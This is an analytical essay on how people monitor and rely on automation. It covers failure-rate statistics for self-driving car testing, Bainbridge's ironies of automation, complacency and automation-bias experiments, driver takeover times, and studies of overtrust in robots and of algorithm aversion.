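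A second source of evidence can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the software's. If another source also picks out 90% of combatants and 1% of civilians, and the officer checks the 189 people on the list against it, it will flag 81 combatants and about one civilian. But an analyst who rereads the phone records the software used may find the same 99 civilians suspicious for the same reasons, and an officer who treated the analyst's agreement as confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice.

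A low base rate can also lead people to rely on a machine too little. Suppose a collision warning sounds six times in 1,000 miles and five of those warnings are false. A driver who ignores every warning will be right five times out of six. She should still brake each time, if it is safe, because braking needlessly does almost no harm and a crash may kill someone. The officer should hold fire even though the flag is almost three times as likely to be right as the collision warning. The right response depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on the probability that the warning is correct.

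Engineers can make a warning rarer or more frequent by changing its threshold, and the best setting depends on the person who hears it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automatic alarm that monitor the same process through noisy and partly overlapping information. They found that the alarm and operator together do not perform best at the threshold engineers usually choose, which gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. For example, suppose a sensitive alarm detects 95 of 100 faults but sounds so often that the operator investigates only 60% of its warnings. Together they find 57 faults. With a less sensitive alarm that detects 80 faults, and whose warnings she investigates 90% of the time, they would find 72.

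### Learning from failures that rarely happen

Most users don't know a machine's error rate and must learn it from experience. If the machine has a constant chance p of failing on each use, its chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A machine with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a record, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure.

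In another invented case, a driver's car has covered 10,000 miles without a mistake. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000 miles, or about one every 3,300 miles. American drivers have about one reported crash every 526,000 miles. Her record therefore cannot rule out that the car, without her supervision, would crash more than 150 times as often as people do. Yet 10,000 miles is probably most of a year's driving, and the car will feel thoroughly tested to her.

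One failure is also weak evidence. If the car fails once in those 10,000 miles, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about one in 1,800 miles to one in 395,000. A driver who permanently stops using the system after one failure may be giving up a system that rarely fails.

Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the same formula. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would spoil the test. They also calculated how far cars would have to drive if some failures did occur:

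| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All of these distances are for 95% confidence, and those in the bottom row also give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Smaller improvements need even longer tests, and showing that self-driving cars cause 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles.

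Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles now exceed every distance in the table for injuries and crashes, though not for deaths. But Waymo could collect those miles only after it removed the human drivers. A company therefore has to decide whether to deploy before it has the best evidence, using simulations, supervised driving and engineering arguments.

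Miles driven elsewhere may not be strong evidence either. The engineer Peter Bishop pointed out on a mailing list that 100 cars could cover a million miles in a year, roughly enough for the crash comparison. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and just as often. A million miles on dry suburban roads would not help with the snow example.

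Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that the RAND calculation ignores everything engineers know before the road test begins. For example, a car may have a simple backup system that stops it, which engineers can verify far more thoroughly than software that has learned from data. Zhao and colleagues combine this earlier confidence with the test results, using the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with what the assessor believes. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Under their formula, about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND distance, would make her 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

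The reduction in required miles depends on the assessor's starting confidence. The same formula requires about 273 million miles if the assessor starts at 50% and about 477 million at 10%. An engineer may have good grounds for starting at 90%, but a car owner who starts there because of an advertisement will need very little experience to become sure of something that may be false.

These calculations also assume that the failure rate stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that a major software update or a move to another country can change it, so miles driven before the change are evidence about a somewhat different machine. They give methods for carrying over part of that evidence, but an assessor has to justify some belief about how the old and new failure rates are related, which a driver whose car updates overnight can seldom do.

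Autonomous weapons are usually used too few times for their record to show a low failure rate. An army that had used one 300 times without a wrongful attack could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100, and it would first have to establish that all 300 attacks were lawful.

### What automation leaves to people

Automation itself may raise the person's own chance of error, which we have so far treated as fixed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She studied industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over if something goes wrong.

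Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These are often the hard and unusual tasks, and the operator gets them regardless of whether people do them well.

The operator also loses practice. Skilled operators bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Her knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet when she has to take over, something is probably wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not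 have those skills.

Someone who takes over control also needs to know the system's present state and what it will probably do next. A person who has been controlling a process by hand already knows this. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act without that knowledge, and a driver who looks up from her phone as the car approaches a barrier has a few seconds at most to gain it.

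Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes, so an operator is unlikely to stay aware of the system's state by watching it all the time. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

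Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether an automated system is working correctly. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than she does, but the company still asks her to check those decisions. She cannot repeat the calculation in time, so she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, there is little reason to rely on her judgement as a safeguard. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

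Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She also described operators who failed to rely on automation. At one plant, they would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

Bainbridge's argument applies to some cars and weapons much more than others. The driver of a partly automated car has the awareness problem in full, but may keep their skills if they often drive by hand. A passenger in a driverless car has neither problem. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a robotaxi that can stop at the kerb often meets that condition. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that nobody should build the system if such a response was impossible and the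 consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her reasoning about fast failures fits missile defence better than a search for fighters in a town. The tasks left to humans can also move to someone outside the vehicle, such as the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals.

### A better machine and a worse team

A little arithmetic turns Bainbridge's argument into a test of the strong reading, that better machines make people's decisions worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 uses and its supervisor catches 80% of them, so two get through. Engineers then halve the machine's errors to 5, but the supervisor now catches only 50% of them, so 2.5 get through. More errors now get past the team, even though the machine makes half as many.

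Part of such a fall in the catch rate could happen even if the supervisor had not changed. She caught 8 of the original 10 errors and missed 2. The engineers may have removed 5 of the 8 she caught, since the errors that were easy for her to spot were probably also the easiest for them to find and fix. With the same skill and effort, she would then catch 3 of the remaining 5 errors, or 60%, and still miss the same 2 hard ones.

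The leftover tasks can therefore cancel out an improvement, but they cannot make the team worse unless the supervisor also loses skill or attention, or the new software introduces errors that are harder to notice. In this example the break-even point is 60%, and the team does worse than before only below it. A supervisor who now catches fewer errors has not necessarily become careless. To find out whether she has, an observer would have to give her the same errors as before.

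A higher error count might still be a reasonable trade. If the supervisor can now watch five machines instead of one, her employer may accept an extra half an error per 1,000 uses to save labour. People the machines could harm may judge that trade differently.

### Can anyone separate human from technical failure?

Some writers would reject the contrast between reliable machines and unreliable people. Bainbridge quotes an earlier paper's remark that "automated systems still are man-machine systems", and she names designers' errors as a major source of operating problems. A technical fault is often a human mistake made earlier, during design. Sorkin and Woods's result also supports the objection, because engineers cannot tell how well an alarm is tuned without knowing who will respond to it.

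*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. This is a fair warning about Premise 3 but does not refute it, because only some variation is a response to circumstances. A driver who trusts her car on a dry road and takes over in snow is adapting as the rule requires, while two officers who reach opposite decisions on the same evidence under the same rules are not.

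The invented supervisor gives a sharper test of the objection. Here are the errors that get through under each combination of machine and supervisor:

| | Supervisor catches 80% | Supervisor catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine makes 10 errors | 2 | 5 |
| Machine makes 5 errors | 1 | 2.5 |

The harm attributed to weaker checking depends on which change is counted first. If the machine improves first, errors fall from 2 to 1, and weaker checking then adds 1.5. If the checking weakens first, it adds 3 errors, and the better machine then removes 2.5. Both calculations are correct, and the example gives no reason to prefer one. Every error that gets through is both a machine error and a missed check, so an investigator could blame either one.

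The objection is therefore right about dividing up blame, and this damages the weak reading of the argument. When an accident needs both a machine error and a human lapse, there may be no true answer to whether people caused "most" of the harm. But we can still use the table to decide what to change next, which is more useful. Starting from 2.5 uncaught errors, restoring the supervisor's catch rate to 80% would prevent 1.5 of them, while halving the machine's errors again would prevent 1.25 if her catch rate stayed at 50%. The claim that human judgement is the weaker part then means that improving it would prevent more of these errors than improving the machine.

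It keeps that meaning only if people's checking can improve while the machine stays the same. If improving the machine always lowered the catch rate to 50%, nobody could reach the cell with 1 error, and it would make little sense to discuss the supervisor's reliability separately from the machine's.

Theory cannot settle whether that happens, or how large any of these effects are in real people. If the supervisor's catch rate had fallen to 70% instead of 50%, only 1.5 errors would have got past the supervisor, and the better machine would have been a clear success. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect the catch rate to fall, but no way to calculate by how much. Researchers have to measure what share of failures people detect and how that share changes as failures become rarer.

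## Experiments on people who monitor automation

In a laboratory, researchers can decide when an automated system fails, so they know which failures a person should have caught. Much of the early work used simplified cockpits. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented their experiment as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described what appears to be the same experiment.

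### A cockpit with imperfect help

Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a target in the middle of a window, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. They also watched four gauges for pointers that strayed out of range, though software did most of this job. When the software detected a stray pointer, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key before the gauge went back to normal on its own.

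Pointers on the gauges strayed 16 times in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the software caught the same number of these faults in every block, either 14 or nine. For the others, it caught 14 in one block and nine in the next, alternating throughout. Everyone did the tasks for two hours, spread over four sessions, and the researchers shut the software off for the last 20 minutes. They had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the software would handle the gauges, but had also warned them that it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

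People whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose software had constant reliability caught about a third. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes but was in every later block. When the software shut off, people used to constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others.

Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. Both groups had been about equally good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand, and they responded equally fast. They also did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the people who caught more faults weren't neglecting their other work. The people who caught fewer could probably have checked the gauges more without doing much worse at their other tasks, so complacency is a reasonable name for what they did.

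The researchers explained the result using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Software that performs identically in block after block gives people little reason to revise their first impression, even if it misses almost half the faults. The set-up may have made this worse, because participants who missed a stray pointer got no message about it and the gauge soon looked normal again.

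*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a neural network model that reproduces both the basic effect and the benefit of varying reliability. This makes it more plausible that the effect comes from ordinary learning. But the model's makers already knew the results it fits, so it is weak evidence that people's minds work the same way.

One result counts against the strong version of the argument, that better machines make people's decisions worse. Among people whose software had constant reliability, those with software that caught 14 faults per block and those with software that caught nine found about the same share of the faults it missed. People and software together therefore missed fewer faults when the software was better. If people caught a third of the faults left to them, 1.3 of the remaining two per block would get through with the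 better software, and 4.7 of the remaining seven with the worse. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in the share people caught, and the software was far less reliable than anything a carmaker would sell. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance with software that was more than 99% reliable, but they had not tested this.

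### Attention and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also found that people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. An earlier American simulation of air traffic control had found that people were no worse at detecting aircraft on conflicting paths when a computer helped.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias affected both experts and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. These findings count against Karlan and Allen's hope that ordinary people can learn when to trust a machine, although practising with a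 system is different from training that deliberately exposes people to its failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey thought complacency and automation bias overlap because attention plays a central part in both. An officer with three other screens to watch is more likely to leave the drone footage unopened, or to watch it without thinking much about what it shows.

Alberdi et al. (2009) warned against blaming complacency whenever someone misses a machine's error. They argued that these misses may instead come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, and that how people use a computer's help depends on the particular case, their skill and the computer's design. The cockpit experiment can't show whether complacency caused any particular miss, because the researchers recorded key presses and so could not tell a participant who never looked at a gauge from one who looked and failed to notice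 the fault.

Removing other tasks helps people monitor automation, but it doesn't make monitoring easy. A driver who leaves her phone alone has only the road to watch, but a motorway can be uneventful for hours, whereas the gauges went wrong every 38 seconds on average. In one simulator experiment, people watched for hazards that a partly automated car might not handle. They detected fewer hazards as a 40-minute drive went on, and reported high workload and stress.

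### What happens as automation does more

Engineers can also change how much of a job they automate. Researchers in this field usually divide a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Drone software might find vehicles in a video feed, identify them as tanks, recommend which one to attack, and fire. The *degree of automation* rises as software takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

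In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation should help while it works and make things worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by members of the team, which combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

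Few of those experiments had published effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
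| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These numbers measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were. The first result is the best supported. The drop in workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse with more automation.

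The pattern looked much stronger in six experiments that compared software that only analyses information with software that also chooses an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. If the second correlation is right, a system that marks possible targets would leave an officer better prepared for its failures than one that recommends a strike. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so more research is needed to confirm it.

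Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it does not show that people should automate less. In a made-up example, a less automated system lets through 3 errors per 1,000 uses when it is working, and its user fails to cope with 20% of its breakdowns. A more automated system lets through 1 error per 1,000 uses, but its user fails to cope with 50% of its breakdowns. If every error does the same harm and both systems break down equally often, the more automated one is safer as long as there are fewer than about seven breakdowns per 1,000 uses.

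Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews' awareness rose, their workload did not fall, and they handled failures no worse. In an earlier exchange, they had doubted that data from simpler systems could predict performance in a complex plant, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not.

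Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. The automation helped crews work through test procedures, and it kept working while a valve in the plant failed. A driver whose tyre bursts while the lane-keeping works has a different problem from one whose lane-keeping steers at a barrier. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness questions covered which readings mattered but not their current values. There were few crews, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

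The first objection is the most serious, because it means the experiment did not test how well crews catch failures of the automation itself. But Jamieson and Skraaning were right that the original evidence was weak, since it came mostly from students doing simplified tasks. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. The lumberjack effect remains unproven for trained weapons crews, though it is reasonable to expect it in students working at a screen.

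### Taking back the wheel

Driving researchers have concentrated on the narrower question of how quickly a driver can take over. *Takeover time* runs from the moment a warning sounds or a hazard appears to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator, perhaps playing a game on a tablet, while the car drives itself. Then a warning sounds because, say, a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane. The volunteer has to look up, understand the scene, decide what to do, and get hands and feet into position. Sensors on the pedals and steering wheel record the first response.

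Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular experimental conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were hardly struggling. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

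| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver has more time before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Driver has a visual task but free hands | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Car gives a warning, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

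At 70 mph, a car travels about 42 metres during the delay caused by holding a device. Holding something seems to delay drivers more than looking at something, so a film on the dashboard would delay them less than a handheld phone. But a driver watching the film may still not know what is in the next lane.

Averages are also a poor guide to safety, because carmakers have to worry about the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals could take much longer than the average, and that collisions are outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages also had a much wider spread. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2% of drivers would then need more than 7 seconds, and about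 0.3% more than 10. A fleet with a million takeovers a year would have about 21,000 in which the driver needed more than 7 seconds.

Drivers can take over quickly but badly. Someone who brakes hard after a second and a half scores well on takeover time, even if a lorry is close behind and the next lane was empty. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of eleven studies in which drivers with more time took over more slowly but did it better. Researchers therefore also measure how hard drivers brake or swerve and how close they come to a crash. Fatigue and alcohol affect how well people drive after taking over, even where they don't clearly affect response time. Bainbridge's worry about the operator's missing knowledge applies here, because a driver can put her hands on the wheel faster than she can work out what the traffic is doing.

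These studies are less informative about partial automation than you would expect from how many there are. Only 62 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from partial automation, and only 34 came from conditions without a warning. The most dangerous failure of a partly automated car is one that the car doesn't detect, so no warning sounds and the driver has to notice it herself. A driver who never notices has no takeover time, so her failure isn't counted in the average.

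How much secondary tasks matter also depends on how often drivers do them. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that drivers who did other tasks while the car drove were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. Some studies of partial automation had found that drivers glanced away from the road much more when the system was on, but the evidence as a whole was mixed, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine the results in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Simulator experiments can measure how much using a phone impairs a driver's takeover, but observing people in their own cars is a better way to learn how often they pick one up.

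### Which way the results are likely to be wrong

Failures happen far more often in these experiments than in real use. In the cockpit experiment, people had to catch 12 faults an hour even with the more reliable software. Google estimated in 2011 that its test cars needed the driver to take over once every 1,000 miles, or about once every 20 hours at 50 mph. Frequent failures remind people to check, and people took over faster the second time, which suggests that even one reminder helps. The experiments therefore probably overstate how many rare failures people would catch. Some of that difference would come from people sensibly checking less, because each check is less likely to find a failure when failures are rare.

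Some researchers get around this by studying the first failure after a long run of good performance, as Wickens, Clegg and colleagues did for decision aids in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. This is closer to real life, but each participant can have only one first failure, so these experiments need many more participants to measure precisely how often people catch the failure.

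Low stakes probably bias the results the other way. A volunteer in a simulator is in no danger, so she may ignore a gauge that she would watch closely in a real aircraft. The instruction to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel would have made this more likely. Real danger should reduce deliberate neglect, but it will help less when someone is trying to pay attention and can't keep it up. Danger also motivates people only if they feel it, and a driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year may not. On the other hand, volunteers know that a researcher is watching them, which probably makes them more careful than they would be alone.

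Short sessions hide some problems and exaggerate others. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes at a time and found no lasting loss of performance when people went back to doing it by hand. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to fly or drive, so this is almost no evidence against Bainbridge's prediction that skills fade over years. Short sessions also leave no time for trust to build up over months of good experience, so on both counts people look better than they would later. But volunteers probably make more mistakes from unfamiliarity than owners would, because they have just met the system and don't know its weak points. An owner may learn that her car fails at roadworks and take over before she reaches them.

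These experiments also provide little evidence about people who don't rely on a machine enough. Participants in the cockpit experiment could not switch the software off, and takeover studies measure how drivers respond to events in which they are supposed to act. Researchers can measure mistakes such as grabbing the wheel from a car that was driving well only if they also test people in situations where the right choice is to leave the machine alone.

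## Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

Experiments that let people accept or reject a machine's output can detect both too little and too much reliance. Most involve aviation, medicine or forecasting, and the participants are often students with little at stake.

### Obeying a prompt that the gauges contradict

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports one of the best-known early experiments. Eighty students flew a simplified aircraft on a computer screen. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed one button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and another when a gauge went into its red zone. Half also had a program that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the program made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

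There were 100 events over eight short flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction at six others. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report on this research for NASA, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it had not announced (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the map or gauges in front of them contradicted them. There is no comparable figure for unaided students, who had no instructions to follow.

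The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But someone who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own judgement added less than one correct response. Someone who treated each instruction as a reminder to look at the gauges could have scored close to 100. The students also failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events where the aid was right, though they may just have been slow or pressed the wrong button.

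Excessive trust does not fully explain these results. Students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%. They underrated the aid and still did not check it enough, which fits Lee and See's point that trust and reliance are different. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference in performance between pairs and people working alone, although the second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve.

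Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found in *Automation Bias* that pilots tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared. An accident investigator who relied on those pilots' recollections could wrongly conclude that they had checked the other indicators.

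### A robot in the smoke

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. Without revealing the study's real purpose, the researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. The robot was controlled by a hidden researcher, who for some volunteers made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before it reached the right one. The researchers then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

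In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) reported that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes before. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller studies of different failures. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions, and three used the marked exit.

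The researchers had expected people to stop following a robot that had already failed. They suggested that people under time pressure had come to see it as an authority figure. One of the researchers, Wagner, later argued in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers cannot assume such laboratory work shows how people behave in a real emergency. The samples are also small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that they have seen fail, the true share of people who would do so could still be as low as about 75%.

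It's also unclear whether following the robot to the back exit was a mistake. There was smoke in the corridor participants had come through, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still be able to guide people to a fire exit. Everyone in the main experiment had a robot, so the results don't show how many would have tried the back exit without one. The dark room is better evidence of overreliance, but only a few people were tested with it.

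The researchers got nearly the opposite result online in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). They gave people 60 seconds to escape from a virtual building, then repeated the test in a different one. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. Among those who chose it in the first round, 29 of 30 chose it again after it had led them straight to the exit, but only 31 of 60 did so after it had failed. Those who gave it up after it failed were right to do so, because the researchers had programmed it to perform the same way in both rounds.

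When the researchers offered a bonus of up to a dollar instead of virtual survival, 42 of 60 people kept using the robot after it had failed. Fifteen of them said they were curious. This is a problem for any low-stakes experiment, because volunteers may follow a bad machine just to see what it does.

### Giving up on a better forecaster

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey of the University of Pennsylvania coined the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, the task was to predict how well business students would do from their admissions data. A statistical model predicted this more accurately than people did. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results, while others saw only human forecasts or none at all. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts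 or a person's.

Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. They were giving up the better option, unlike the people who gave up the virtual robot.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore seemed to find the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received a second estimate as advice, and could then revise their guess. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. The *weight of advice* is how far someone moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and their first guess. If a participant guesses 60 kg, sees advice of 80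 kg and settles on 69 kg, the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. The average was about 0.45 for advice labelled as an algorithm's and about 0.30 for advice labelled as other people's.

Even a weight of 0.45 is probably too low. When two estimates are independent and equally accurate, it is best to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, its estimate should get more. People can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely too much on their own estimates.

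### Specialists with an AI system

The people in the forecasting and weight-guessing experiments were mostly amateurs. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

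With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they could take their time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown. To look for automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a common method of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, or 7%, an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, moving towards the AI's estimate did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates became more accurate on average.

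The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right, while the 65% from the cockpit counts only wrong instructions, so the two figures cannot be compared. If the AI had been wrong and the expert right at first in a quarter of the judgements, the 38 changes would be 27% of the cases where such an error was possible. However, the experts never repeated the task without the AI, and estimates of this kind vary a lot, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a review of earlier medical experiments that found rates of 6% to 11%, and another review that found wrong clinical judgements were 26% more likely when the software's advice was wrong.

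### What decides which error people make

People can hold a mistake against a machine only if they notice it. In the *Algorithm Aversion* experiments, participants saw the model's errors next to the correct answers. Logg and her colleagues gave their participants no such record, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. A student in the simulated cockpit who obeyed a false prompt without looking at the gauge would not have known that the aid had failed. The kind of task the machine failed at probably matters too. The virtual robot failed at the same job people needed it for next, whereas the real one got lost before the alarm and might still have been able to lead people out.

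Confidence in their own ability makes people rely less on a machine's advice. Logg and her colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. This would protect them from its errors, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that it could also lead them to disregard good advice.

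The tasks also differed in the kind of choice they required. Participants in the *Algorithm Aversion* experiments made one decision about all the forecasts to come, much as a driver decides whether to use her car's automation at all. Students in the cockpit made a new decision at every prompt, as a driver does while supervising the automation. These experiments make it likely that the same driver could make both errors, refusing to switch on a good system after one scare, or switching it on and then not watching the road. But none of the experiments followed one person through both choices.

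Time pressure has a less certain effect. The countdown raised the weight pathologists gave to the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, but they accepted a wrong answer in place of a right one 19 times both with and without it. Their estimates in those cases were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of a difference. Rosbach and colleagues mention other experiments in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

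Danger may also make people less willing to rely on a machine in the first place. In the online robot experiments, 85% of people chose the guide when only money was at stake, and 70% did when their virtual survival was at stake. Many who declined in the emergency wrote that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The robots looked different in the two experiments, which could explain some of the gap.

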